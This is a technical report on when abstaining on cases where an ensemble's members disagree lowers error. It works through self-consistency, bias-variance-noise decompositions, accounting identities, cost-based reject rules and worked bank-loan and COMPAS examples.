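# Abstaining where an ensemble disagrees: why errors gather there, and when abstaining lowers the error rate

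## Ensembles, agreement, and the three sources of error

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "will repay" or "will default". Machine learning produces a classifier by fitting a model to a training set of past cases with recorded labels. An ensemble is several such models, called members, trained for the same task and applied to the same case. The vote is the label that the largest number of members choose. Usually the ensemble returns the vote, however close it was. It can instead abstain when members disagree too much, returning no label and leaving the case to a person or another procedure.

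Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, illustrate a split vote with two people from the COMPAS data, a widely used set of criminal-justice records. Their version has 6,167 examples, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. They used the same procedure to train logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, on different resamples of the training data. Every model predicted that the first person would reoffend, but only half predicted that the second would. If a court picked one of these models at random, the second person would be equally likely to get either prediction.

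The two people are extremes: Cooper and colleagues searched the test set for the most and the least consistent person, so the figure doesn't show how common either kind is. Their introduction mentions 100 models, but the appendix on reproducing the figure describes ten, which split 10–0 on the first person and 5–5 on the second. In a larger experiment in the same paper, 101 random forests (each a collection of decision trees) split about evenly on nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases.

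### How members come to differ

Identical models never disagree, so an ensemble needs some randomness in its training. The classic way to supply it is bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). Each member trains on its own sample of N cases, drawn at random from a training set of N cases, with each case put back before the next draw. The members then vote.

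Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, give an example of resampling with training cases numbered 1 to 8. The first member's training set is 2, 7, 8, 3, 7, 6, 3, 1, which repeats cases 3 and 7 and omits 4 and 5. The second member's set includes 4 and 5 but omits 3. The chance that a resample omits a given case is (1 − 1/N)^N, about 34% for eight cases and about 37% for large N. Any two members therefore learn from noticeably different data.

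Whether this changes their predictions depends on the learning method. Breiman called a method unstable if a small change in the training set can produce a large change in the model. He counted decision trees and neural networks as unstable, and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a case by looking at the most similar training cases, as stable. Bagged trees made fewer errors than single trees on every classification dataset he tried, by between 6% and 77%. On one simulated dataset, where no classifier could get below 14% error, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases and the vote of 50 trees misclassified 19.3%. He warned that bagging a stable classifier is not a good idea.

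Members can also differ without any resampling. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) lists initialization, data shuffling and optimization as sources of randomness in modern models. Opitz and Maclin found that ensembles of neural networks trained on the full data from different random starting weights often did as well as bagged ensembles. Cooper and colleagues tried to remove these other sources of randomness so that splits in their votes would reflect the training data.

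Resampling imitates collecting new data, probably imperfectly. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, tested this by splitting an image dataset into many separate training sets, which let them compute the true bias and variance (both defined below, though their experiments used a different loss). Bootstrap estimates were too low for variance and too high for bias, so the members of a bagged ensemble may well agree more than models trained on fresh data would.

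### Majority share and self-consistency

The majority share, m, is the fraction of members that choose the winning label. The minority share, d, is 1 − m. If 87 of 101 members choose the same label, m is about 0.861 and d about 0.139.

Cooper and colleagues measure agreement differently. Their self-consistency, SC, is the probability that two members drawn at random agree on the example. Suppose B members vote on a two-label problem, with B0 choosing label 0 and B1 choosing label 1. There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different members, and 2·B0·B1 of those pairs disagree, so

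SC = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)).

For a large ensemble this becomes SC = 1 − 2m(1 − m). Solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2·SC − 1)) / 2.

A self-consistency (SC) of 0.75 means that about 85% of the members agree, since m = (1 + √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.854. With 101 members, 86 votes on one side give an SC of 0.745 and 87 give 0.759, so an example needs 87 votes to reach 0.75.

| Majority share m | SC, very large ensemble | SC, ten members |
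|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SC changes little near an even split, and it depends on the size of the ensemble. With five members, a 4–1 vote has an SC of only 0.60, so a cut-off of 0.75 would require a unanimous vote. The majority share is easier to interpret, and the rest of this report uses it to measure agreement.

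The conversion works only for two labels. With three, a 50–50–0 split and a 50–25–25 split have the same majority share, but in a large ensemble their self-consistencies are 0.50 and 0.375. In work on language models, "self-consistency" usually refers to a voting procedure rather than this pairwise probability. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most frequent.

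Both measures depend on the learning process as well as the person, so another process can give the same person a different score. On COMPAS, a cut-off of 0.75 leaves about 23% of people without a prediction when the ensemble's members are logistic regressions, and almost half when they are random forests. Neither measure uses the recorded label, so both can show full agreement when every member is wrong.

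### Noise, bias and variance

Right-or-wrong loss (0-1 loss) is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Three sources can contribute to this error, and defining them requires two reference points.

Two people with identical records may go on to do different things, so even the best possible label for a record can be wrong. The best possible label is the one that is correct most often among everyone with that record. Noise, n, is the probability that the observed label differs from the best possible label. No classifier that sees only the record can have an error rate below n on that record.

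The other reference point is the vote of an ensemble so large that more members would not change the result. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, calls this the main prediction. Under this loss, an example is biased if the main prediction differs from the best possible label, and unbiased otherwise. Variance on a single example is the probability that a randomly drawn member differs from the main prediction, which is the minority share d of the very large ensemble.

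Each of the three invented rows below shows one source of error alone, using ten votes. Each row represents a small sample from a very large ensemble that splits the same way.

| Source | Ten votes | Best possible label | Observed label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | Every member gave the best label, and this person was an exception |
| Bias | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | Every member made the same mistake |
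| Variance | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | The vote is right, but a member drawn at random errs 3 times in 10 |

Nobody can tell the noise row from the bias row using only the votes and the observed labels, because both rows show ten members agreeing on a label that differs from the recorded one. Telling them apart requires the best possible label, which is unknown for real data. Domingos avoided this problem in his experiments by assuming that noise was zero. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, objects that this assumption drastically overstates bias, because it counts all the randomness in the labels as bias, and that it can lead people to choose a more flexible model when they need a less flexible one.

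On real examples, the sources of error mix. Breiman works through a case in which the best possible label is correct 90% of the time and 60% of members choose it. A single member is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The vote always gives the best possible label, so it is right 90% of the time. Of the single member's 42% error, 10 points are noise, which the vote shares, and 32 are variance, which the vote removes. If 60% of members choose the worse label instead, the example is biased, and a single member is right 42% of the time but the vote only 10%. Voting removes the variation among members in both cases, but in the second case that variation produced most of a single member's right answers.

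### Why definitions of variance differ

When the prediction is a number and the loss is the squared error, variance measures how much predictions scatter and also equals the error that the scatter adds. James points out that these are different quantities for other losses, and that no definition of variance is generally accepted for those losses.

His example has three labels, which are correct with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two classifiers both choose the second label half the time. The first classifier chooses the first label with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.1, and the second classifier reverses these two probabilities, so their scatter is identical. A classifier that always chose the second label would err 60% of the time, while these two err 59% and 71% of the time. The same scatter therefore lowers the error rate by one percentage point in the first classifier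 and raises it by eleven in the second.

Different authors have given up different properties to define bias and variance for 0-1 loss. Kong and Dietterich (1995) defined variance as the error left after subtracting bias, which can make the variance negative. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, avoided negative variance, but their definition assigns some bias even to the best possible classifier, which both Domingos and James criticize. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that 0-1 loss has no clean decomposition, meaning one in which bias and variance keep their essential properties and still add up to the expected loss.

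For a voting ensemble, the practical choice is between Domingos's definition and that of Cooper and colleagues, who measure how often two members disagree with each other. With two labels and equal costs, their measure for a large ensemble is 1 − SC, or 2d(1 − d). At d = 0.1, their measure is 0.18 and Domingos's is 0.10. At an even split, both are 0.5.

Cooper and colleagues have two main complaints about the main prediction. The first is that it can flip when the vote is close, so 101 models might split 51–50 one way and 103 models might go the other way. The second is that it need not be the majority label when one kind of mistake counts more than the other. Say 60 members of 100 predict reoffending, and a false alarm counts twice as much as a miss. Predicting reoffending then conflicts with 40 votes that count 2 each, for a total of 80, while predicting the opposite conflicts with 60 votes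 that count 1 each, for a total of 60, so the main prediction is the minority's label.

The complaint about costs does not apply under right-or-wrong loss, where the main prediction is always the majority label. The complaint about close votes is fair, and a difficulty remains because 101 members cannot settle whether a nearly even example is biased. But this is mostly a reason to distrust close votes, which one can do under either definition. With two labels, 2d(1 − d) rises with d up to the even split, so both definitions rank examples the same way and would withhold the same ones. Domingos's definition also has a formula relating variance to error, which Cooper and colleagues acknowledge theirs lacks. From here on, variance on an example means Domingos's quantity, the minority share of a very large ensemble.

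### Withholding a prediction

Letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to Chow's reject option, which weighs the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for giving no answer. Later work is called learning to reject, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) cites Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) and Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) as early examples. An ensemble can apply the same idea by counting the votes on an example and returning the winning label if the majority share m reaches a threshold κ, and nothing otherwise. Cooper and colleagues instead set a threshold on self-consistency. They use 0.75 as an illustration, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.854, and note that the right value depends on the task.

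## Decide which error is supposed to fall

An ensemble that abstains below a threshold κ splits its cases into a retained set, which get a label, and an abstained set, which do not. The claim that this "lowers the error" can mean any of four things:

- The ensemble makes fewer mistakes in total.
- Member error is lower on the retained set than on all cases.
- Vote error is lower on the retained set than on all cases.
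- The total cost is lower, counting both mistakes and abstentions.

Abstaining almost automatically reduces the number of mistakes. An abstention doesn't count as a mistake, so withholding a label never raises the total, and lowers it whenever the label would have been wrong. A classifier that abstains on everything makes no mistakes. But the two error rates and the cost can each go up or down, and one can improve while another gets worse.

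### The accounting identity

Let T be the number of test cases, with U in the abstained set and V in the retained set, so that T = U + V. Let t, u and v be the error rates on all cases, on the abstained set and on the retained set. All three must describe the same predictor, and u counts the labels it would have given if it had not abstained. Every mistake is in one set or the other, so

T·t = U·u + V·v.

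This makes t a weighted average of u and v. Substituting V = T − U or U = T − V and rearranging gives

t − v = (U/T)(u − v) and u − t = (V/T)(u − v).

If neither set is empty, U/T and V/T are positive, so t − v, u − t and u − v all have the same sign. The retained error is therefore lower than the original error exactly when u exceeds v, or equivalently, when u exceeds t. The drop equals the abstained share of cases times u − v. For example, if 20% of cases are in the abstained set and u is 30 points above v, the error rate falls by 6 points.

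Suppose two banks each test a classifier on 1,000 past loans and abstain on 200 of them.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 200 abstained | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Wrong among the 800 retained | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
| Mistakes, before and after abstaining | 160 → 80 | 180 → 160 |
| Error rate, before and after abstaining | 16% → 10% | 18% → 20% |

Bank B's mistakes fall from 180 to 160, but its error rate rises by two points because it abstained on its easier loans. The bank could truthfully advertise the drop in mistakes, so a count of mistakes means little without the coverage.

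The identity holds for any u and v, so Bank B's figures satisfy it just as well as Bank A's, and it cannot show that u is larger. Cooper and colleagues include the same identity in their argument that the abstained set must have the higher error, but their conclusion depends on a separate assumption that bias and noise are equally common in both sets. They consider this reasonable on average in their setup. But if the retained cases had much more noise or bias than the abstained ones, the result could look like Bank B's.

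*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a method that keeps every candidate classifier that is consistent with the training data and predicts only when all of them agree. If we assume that one of the candidates is always right, a unanimous prediction must be right too, so v is zero. But no candidate can always be right when the labels are noisy. For the general case, Balsubramani offers the intuition that a classifier abstains when it is unsure, and being unsure implies that it would err relatively often.

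That intuition can fail. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) prove that stricter abstention cannot raise the retained error if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. This condition is u ≥ v applied at every threshold. They tested language models on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, using a confidence score based on how well the evidence supported or contradicted the answer. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 51.5% of all questions, 54.2% of those retained at 90% coverage, and 56.0% of those retained at 80% coverage. Abstaining on a fifth of the questions reduced its mistakes per 100 questions from 51.5 to about 45, even though its error rate rose. By the identity, it was wrong on only about a third of the questions removed.

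All six models tested had a higher retained error at both coverage levels than on the full set. Abstaining on many more questions did help, since GPT-4o mini's retained error averaged 41.1% over all coverage levels. On SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 60.5% to 50.6% at 80% coverage. These results show that a plausible confidence score can pick out the wrong cases on one dataset and the right ones on another. The score doesn't measure disagreement between ensemble members, so the results don't show that voting would fail on PubMedQA.

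### Compare with abstaining at random

A simple control is to abstain on the same number of cases, chosen at random. On average, a random abstained set has the same error rate as the full test set (u = t), so the expected retained error is also t. The formula for retained error in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the same result. It weights each case's expected loss by the probability of retaining that case, then divides by coverage. If that probability is the same for every case, it cancels with the coverage and leaves the expected loss over all cases.

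Random abstention still removes mistakes. If Bank A abstained on 200 random loans, it would remove 32 mistakes on average, leaving 128 and a 16% error rate, whereas its actual rule leaves 80 mistakes. Random abstention would leave Bank B with 144 mistakes on average, which is better than the 160 its actual rule leaves.

The control also shows how much the retained error could change by luck. For Bank A, its standard deviation under random abstention is about 0.6 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points is far too large to be luck. With only 100 test loans and 20 abstentions, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, and a fall from 16% to 14% could easily be luck.

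The identity also limits how good or bad a rule can be. The best possible rule abstains on as many mistakes as it can. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) expresses this as a ceiling on retained accuracy: 100% if coverage is no higher than the original accuracy, and otherwise the original accuracy divided by coverage. Bank A has 160 mistakes, so 200 abstentions could in principle remove all of them. With 100 abstentions, at least 60 mistakes would remain among 900 loans, an error rate of 6.7%. If 200 abstentions removed no mistakes, the error rate would rise to 20%. Bank A's 10% is better than the 16% expected from abstaining at random, but well short of the best possible result of zero, which noise makes unattainable in practice.

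### Member error and vote error can move in opposite directions

Suppose Bank A's figures describe a single member drawn at random. On each of the 200 loans where the ensemble abstains, 60% of members are right and 40% are wrong. All the members agree on the other 800 loans, and they are wrong on 80 of them. Abstaining lowers the randomly drawn member's error rate from 16% to 10%, as before.

The majority vote is right on all 200 abstained loans. Its only mistakes are on the 80 loans where every member is wrong, so abstaining raises its error rate from 8% to 10%, even though the same abstentions lower a single member's error rate.

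If the bank runs one model and uses the ensemble only to flag doubtful cases, it should compare that model's error rate on all cases with its error rate on the cases retained. If the bank would use the ensemble's vote even without abstaining, it should make the same comparison for the vote.

Published results sometimes mix the two. On Old Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, Cooper and colleagues report an average error of 17% for single random forests on all cases and 8% for the ensemble on the cases it retained. This comparison both replaces one model with a vote and drops the difficult cases. The same comparison at Bank A would show a fall from 16% to 10%, even though abstaining raised the vote's error rate. Abstaining probably helped on Old Adult, where the abstained set had an error rate near 40%, but measuring how much requires the vote's error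 on all cases.

### Put a price on abstaining

An abstention is rarely free. Balsubramani gives the example of a general practitioner who can refer a puzzling patient to a specialist, which avoids a risky diagnosis but costs time and money. To compare the two costs, count each mistake as 1 and each abstention as c. Answering every case costs T·t, and abstaining on U of them costs V·v + c·U. By the identity, the change in cost is

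(V·v + c·U) − T·t = U(c − u).

Abstaining on a set therefore lowers the total penalty exactly when the set's error rate u exceeds the penalty c for abstaining on one case. This is Chow's rule applied to a whole set. In its usual form, the rule is to abstain on a case when the best label's probability of being wrong exceeds c, and to give that label otherwise. At exactly c, the two choices are equally good.

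Retained error falls when u exceeds t, while cost falls when u exceeds c, so the two can disagree in either direction:

| | Price c | Retained error | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.25 | falls, 16% → 10% | 160 | 80 + 50 = 130 |
| Bank A | 0.50 | falls, 16% → 10% | 160 | 80 + 100 = 180 |
| Bank B | 0.05 | rises, 18% → 20% | 180 | 160 + 10 = 170 |

At a price of 0.50, Bank A spends 100 on abstentions to avoid 80 mistakes, so answering every case would be cheaper. Its rule is still much better than random abstention, which would cost 228 on average. At a price of 0.05, Bank B's rule saves money even though its retained error rises, but random abstention would save more, with an average cost of 154. When random abstention saves money, t is above c, and abstaining on every case costs the bank less than answering every case.

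The penalty for abstaining, c, should include whatever happens to the case next. Suppose a loan officer reviews each abstained loan, a review costs 0.05 times as much as a mistake, and the officer is wrong on 15% of these loans. Then c is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The officer's error rate must be measured on the abstained loans, since loans that split an ensemble may be hard for people too. The penalty can also differ between cases, and the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this.

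With two labels, if an abstention counts as 0.20 of an error, Chow's rule gives a label only when its probability of being correct is above 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond that, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An ensemble's majority share therefore doesn't have to equal the probability of being correct, as long as it separates the cases where that probability is above 0.80 from the rest.

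A set can pass the cost test as a whole and still include cases that should have received a label. Suppose that of Bank A's 200 abstained loans, the 100 with the closest votes are 50% wrong and the other 100 are 30% wrong. At a price of 0.35 per abstention, abstaining on all 200 costs 80 for the remaining mistakes plus 70 for the abstentions. That total of 150 is less than the 160 for answering everything, but abstaining only on the 100 closest votes costs even less, at 110 + 35 = 145. Whether to abstain on more cases depends on the error rate of those extra cases, which the average over the whole abstained set can hide. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same relation using the curve that plots mistakes against abstentions, whose slope at any point equals the rejection threshold under the optimal rule.

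### When there is no agreed price

Sometimes nobody can say how large the penalty for abstaining should be. Franc and colleagues mention the case where the penalties for mistakes and abstentions are in different physical units. Setting the abstention penalty to zero does not solve the problem, because a classifier that abstains on everything then has zero loss, and no other classifier can beat it. Abdaljalil and colleagues do set this penalty to zero in their loss, but they also report error at fixed coverages, so a classifier that always abstains would not appear successful.

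The two standard alternatives to assigning costs to errors and abstentions are to fix the coverage, or to limit the error rate among labeled cases and label as many as possible within that limit. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered the first for machines that read damaged print, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate as an alternative to minimizing expected cost. A bank whose staff can review 200 loans a week would probably fix the coverage, while one with a contractual error limit would fix the error rate.

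Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule: retain the cases with the lowest probability of error and abstain above some cut-off, with a random choice sometimes needed for cases exactly at the cut-off. The approaches differ only in where they put the cut-off. Any score that puts the cases in the same order as their error probabilities can be used instead of those probabilities. For majority share to work as that score, the predictor the ensemble will actually use must be wrong more often on cases with lower shares.

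## Why disagreement means error for a single model

When two models give the same case different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If only two labels are possible, exactly one is wrong. This relates disagreement to the error of a single member without assuming anything about bias or noise.

Suppose a bank trains two models that average 160 mistakes each on 1,000 past loans and disagree about 120 of the loans. One model is right and the other wrong on each of those 120, so a model picked at random errs on half of them, or 60, on average. Both models make the other 100 mistakes, which fall on the 880 loans where they agree. Abstaining whenever the two disagree therefore lowers a randomly picked model's error rate from 16% to 11.4%.

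### The least error a split vote allows

The same reasoning works for an ensemble of any size. With two labels, 0 and 1, let p be the fraction of members that choose label 1 on an example, and let η be the probability that the observed label is 1. A member drawn at random can err by choosing 1 when the label is 0, with probability p(1 − η), or by choosing 0 when the label is 1, with probability (1 − p)η. Adding these gives

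member error = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + η(1 − 2p).

As η goes from 0 to 1, this moves in a straight line from p to 1 − p. One of those ends is the majority share m and the other is 1 − m, so

1 − m ≤ member error ≤ m.

The multiplication assumes only that knowing which member was drawn gives no further information about the observed label. This holds when the models never saw that label in training. Noise and bias affect where the error falls between the two bounds but can't move it outside them.

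| Votes of 100 members | Lowest member error | Highest member error |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 60% |
| 75–25 | 25% | 75% |
| 85–15 | 15% | 85% |
| 95–5 | 5% | 95% |
| 100–0 | 0% | 100% |

Disagreement guarantees some error, and at an even split the error is exactly one half, whatever the label turns out to be. The models in the COMPAS example split evenly on the second person, so a model drawn at random from them had a 50% chance of being wrong about that person, regardless of what the person later did. A unanimous vote places no limit on the error, because the models could all be wrong.

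For a case with a known outcome, η is 0 or 1, and the member error equals the minority share d if the vote was right and 1 − d if it was wrong. These are the ends of the range, and when the outcome is uncertain, the error falls between them. In Breiman's 60–40 example, a single member errs 42% of the time, close to the lower limit of 40%. The bound applies only to a member drawn at random, since the vote itself could be right on every 51–49 split.

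With more than two labels, a member errs whenever it does not choose the observed label, so its error is one minus the share of members that chose that label. No label has a share above m, so the error is still at least 1 − m. The upper limit no longer holds, because the observed label may have received few votes or none:

| Votes for labels A, B and C | If the label is A | If the label is B | If the label is C |
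|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50–0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 50–25–25 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 40–30–30 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The lower limit can now exceed one half, as in the last row. If the votes split equally among K labels, a member's error is exactly 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten labels. Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of error when there are more labels.

Numerical predictions have a similar lower limit. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves, for squared error and a wider family of losses, that the members' average loss equals the loss of their combined prediction plus the members' average scatter around it. A loss can't be negative, so the members' average loss is at least the scatter. If two members predict 0.3 and 0.7 when the truth is 1, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. Their mean prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25, and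 the scatter is the other 0.04. Scatter always adds to the members' loss under squared error, but under right-or-wrong loss with two labels, the minority share d adds to the vote's loss of 0 when the vote is right and subtracts from its loss of 1 when the vote is wrong. The members' average loss is still at least d in both cases, because 1 − d is never smaller than d.

### A test based on the minority share

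Let dU be the average minority share on the abstained set. Each example there has a member error of at least its own minority share, so averaging over the set gives u ≥ dU. If the overall member error t is below dU, then u is above t, and by the accounting identity the retained error must be below t:

**If t < dU, abstaining lowers the member error.**

Anyone can compute dU by counting votes. Only t requires labels, and many organisations already have an estimate of their model's overall error rate, though that estimate has to describe the same kind of cases.

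Sometimes the threshold alone guarantees that abstaining lowers the member error. With κ = 0.75, every abstained example has a majority share below 0.75 and so a minority share above 0.25. Abstaining therefore lowers the member error whenever t is 25% or less, provided the rule abstains on some examples and retains others. With κ = 0.854, the same holds whenever t is 14.6% or less. The higher threshold gives a weaker guarantee because the rule then also abstains on examples where members mostly agree.

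Cooper and colleagues' cut-off of 0.75 applies to self-consistency, not majority share, so the guaranteed minimum error rate under their rule is about 15% rather than 25%.

The average minority share among abstained examples, dU, usually gives a stronger lower bound on a single model's error there than the threshold does. With 101 members and a self-consistency cut-off of 0.75, abstained examples have between 15 and 50 dissenting votes. The threshold alone therefore guarantees an error rate of about 15%, but if the vote counts are spread evenly over that range, dU is about 32%. On Old Adult, single random forests averaged 17% error, so a bound of 15% would not have shown that abstaining lowers the error rate, but a bound of 32% would have.

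The identity also gives the size of the improvement. Since t − v = (U/V)(u − t),

t − v ≥ (U/V)(dU − t).

If an ensemble abstains on 20% of cases, with dU = 0.32 and t = 0.17, the retained error falls by at least 0.25 × (0.32 − 0.17), or 3.75 percentage points. Bank A had a minority share of 40% on each of its 200 abstained loans, so its retained error was guaranteed to fall by at least 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.16), or 6 points. It fell by exactly 6 points because the vote was right on every abstained loan.

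Bank B's model was wrong on only 10% of the abstained loans. If Bank B had drawn that model from an ensemble and abstained on majority shares below 0.854, the error on the abstained loans would have been at least 14.6%. It could still have been lower than the error on the rest, for example 16% compared with 20%.

Sometimes labels are available only for the retained set. For example, a bank may learn whether people repaid the loans its model decided on automatically, but not the ones it passed to another lender. The test can then use the retained error v instead of t. If v is below dU, then u ≥ dU > v, so abstaining lowered the member error. This version passes whenever the original does, and sometimes when the original fails.

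If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c, abstaining lowers the total loss exactly when the abstained error u exceeds c. For a single model, u is at least dU, so abstaining lowers the loss whenever dU exceeds c, which can be checked without labels. If c is 0.10 and dU, the average minority share on the abstained set, is 0.32, abstaining lowers the bank's loss by at least 0.22 of a mistake per abstained case.

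Abstaining may still lower the error of a model that fails the test. For example, a model with 35% error and a dU of 30% fails, but its abstained error may be 45%. With two labels, the upper limit can show that abstaining raises the error, but only if t is above 1 − dU, which requires a model that is wrong more than half the time.

### A model drawn from the ensemble and a newly trained one

The guarantee holds exactly for members of the ensemble that voted. A bank might instead deploy a new model trained in the same way and use the ensemble only to flag doubtful cases. The lower limit on the new model's error rate depends on how a very large ensemble would split, and the observed votes only estimate that split.

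A rule that picks examples with split votes will pick some that split by chance. Suppose 5% of a very large ensemble would dissent on some example. Among ten members, the chance of at least two dissenters is about 8.6%. The observed minority share would then be 20% or more, while a new model might err only 5% of the time. With 101 members, abstention at a self-consistency of 0.75 requires 15 dissenters, and the chance of getting that many is negligible.

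A simple remedy is to use half of the members to choose where to abstain and the other half to measure the minority share, so that choosing the cases no longer inflates the measurement. The remaining error is conservative, since the minority share in a small ensemble is slightly too low on average. This happens because the winning label is whichever one got the most votes in that sample. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* reports a related problem, that simple frequency estimates of bias and variance are biased.

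### The argument from equal bias and noise

Cooper and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that the abstained set has the higher error rate even without a comparison like t < dU. They say that examples with low self-consistency contain more error caused by variance. If bias and noise are equally distributed across the sets, only variance differs, so the abstained set must have the higher error rate (u > v). Cooper's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, repeats the argument unchanged.

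They treat noise as constant because it belongs to the data, which retraining a model on another resample doesn't change. They treat bias as constant because it comes from the chosen class of models, which every member shares. Both reasons concern differences between members, but abstaining separates examples, and bias and noise can vary a great deal from one example to another. An ensemble of linear models might be badly biased about self-employed applicants and about nobody else. If its members also agree about those applicants, all of that bias ends up in the retained set.

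The argument also requires that variance add to error. With 0-1 loss, variance increases error on some examples and reduces it on others, so equal bias alone isn't enough for the conclusion to follow. We need a formula for member error in terms of all three sources to find out when it does.

Start with one example and two labels. Let B be 1 if the example is biased and 0 if it isn't, and let d be the minority share of a very large ensemble. On an unbiased example, the dissenting members are the ones that miss the best possible label, so a random member misses it with probability d. On a biased example, the majority misses it, so the probability is 1 − d. One expression covers both cases:

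probability of missing the best possible label = B + (1 − 2B)d.

Call this r. The observed label differs from the best possible label with probability n. With only two labels, a member is wrong if it misses the best label and the observed label doesn't, or the other way round. If both differ from the best label, they match each other and the member is right by luck. Therefore

member error = r(1 − n) + (1 − r)n = n + (1 − 2n)r,

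and substituting for r gives

member error = n + (1 − 2n)(B + (1 − 2B)d).

This is a rearrangement of the decomposition that Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, introduced. James pointed out that its coefficients themselves depend on bias and variance, so bias, variance and noise multiply each other instead of simply adding up. The multiplication is easier to see in a member's chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, which is

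(1 − 2n)(1 − 2B)(1 − 2d).

This lead is 1 when there is no noise, bias or variance. Noise and variance each shrink it towards zero, and bias reverses its sign. Breiman's example has n = 0.1, B = 0 and d = 0.4, so the lead is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16, which matches the difference between 58% right answers and 42% wrong ones.

Now average over a set of examples. Let b be the share of examples that are biased, and let n and d stand for the averages of noise and minority share. If bias, noise and minority share vary independently of one another within the set, then

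member error = n + (1 − 2n)(b + (1 − 2b)d).

If b and n are also the same in the abstained set and the retained set, subtracting one error rate from the other leaves

u − v = (1 − 2n)(1 − 2b)(dU − dV),

where dV is the average minority share on the retained set. The last factor is positive because the rule puts the examples with higher minority shares in the abstained set. Whether u exceeds v therefore depends on the signs of the other two factors.

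Noise poses no problem as long as it is equal. *Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers* (2021) notes that with two labels the best possible label can't be wrong more than half the time, so 1 − 2n is never negative, and it is zero only if every outcome is a coin flip. Bias has no such limit. A learning method could favour the wrong label on most examples, although few people would knowingly deploy one that did.

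The table shows the effect of b when there is no noise, dU is 0.40 and dV is 0.05.

| Share of biased examples in both sets | Abstained error u | Retained error v | u − v, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| 10% | 42% | 14% | 28 |
| 30% | 46% | 32% | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 59% | −7 |

Adding 10% noise to the 10% bias multiplies the gap by 0.8, shrinking it from 28 points to 22.4. An ensemble that abstained on a fifth of the cases would lower its member error from 25.7% to 21.2%. Equal bias and noise make abstaining less effective, but they can't make it raise the error rate while both are below one half.

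So Cooper and colleagues' conclusion is right under their assumption plus two others: b and n are below one half, and within each set neither is correlated with d, or with the other. The condition about correlation is easy to overlook, and equal averages don't guarantee it. Suppose there is no noise, κ is 0.854, and exactly 10% of the examples in each set are biased:

| | Minority share on unbiased examples | Minority share on biased examples | Member error |
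|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained set | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 19.4% |
| Retained set | 0.14 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 1 = 22.6% |

The average minority share is 19.4% on the abstained set and 12.6% on the retained set. By the formula, the error on the abstained set should be 5.4 points higher, but it is 3.2 points lower. Members split evenly on the biased examples in the abstained set, so half the members are right, while every member is wrong on the biased examples in the retained set. These numbers are contrived, since nearly all the unbiased examples fall just above or just below the threshold. A more ordinary spread of votes would give a wider gap between the two sets.

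### Variance lowers error on a biased example

On a biased example with two labels, most members miss the best possible label, so every dissenting member gives it. With 100 members and no noise, a member drawn at random is always wrong if all 100 agree on the worse label, and right 30% of the time if 30 dissent. More disagreement therefore means less error, the opposite of what happens on an unbiased example.

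Domingos tested how much this matters for decision trees. For each of 30 public datasets, he trained 100 trees on resamples of the training data, and he repeated this with different limits on tree depth. At any given depth, variance typically removed enough error on biased examples to offset a large part of the error it added on unbiased ones. He suggests that this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees can classify so well. The true offset is probably smaller than he measured, because he assumed zero noise, which overstates bias.

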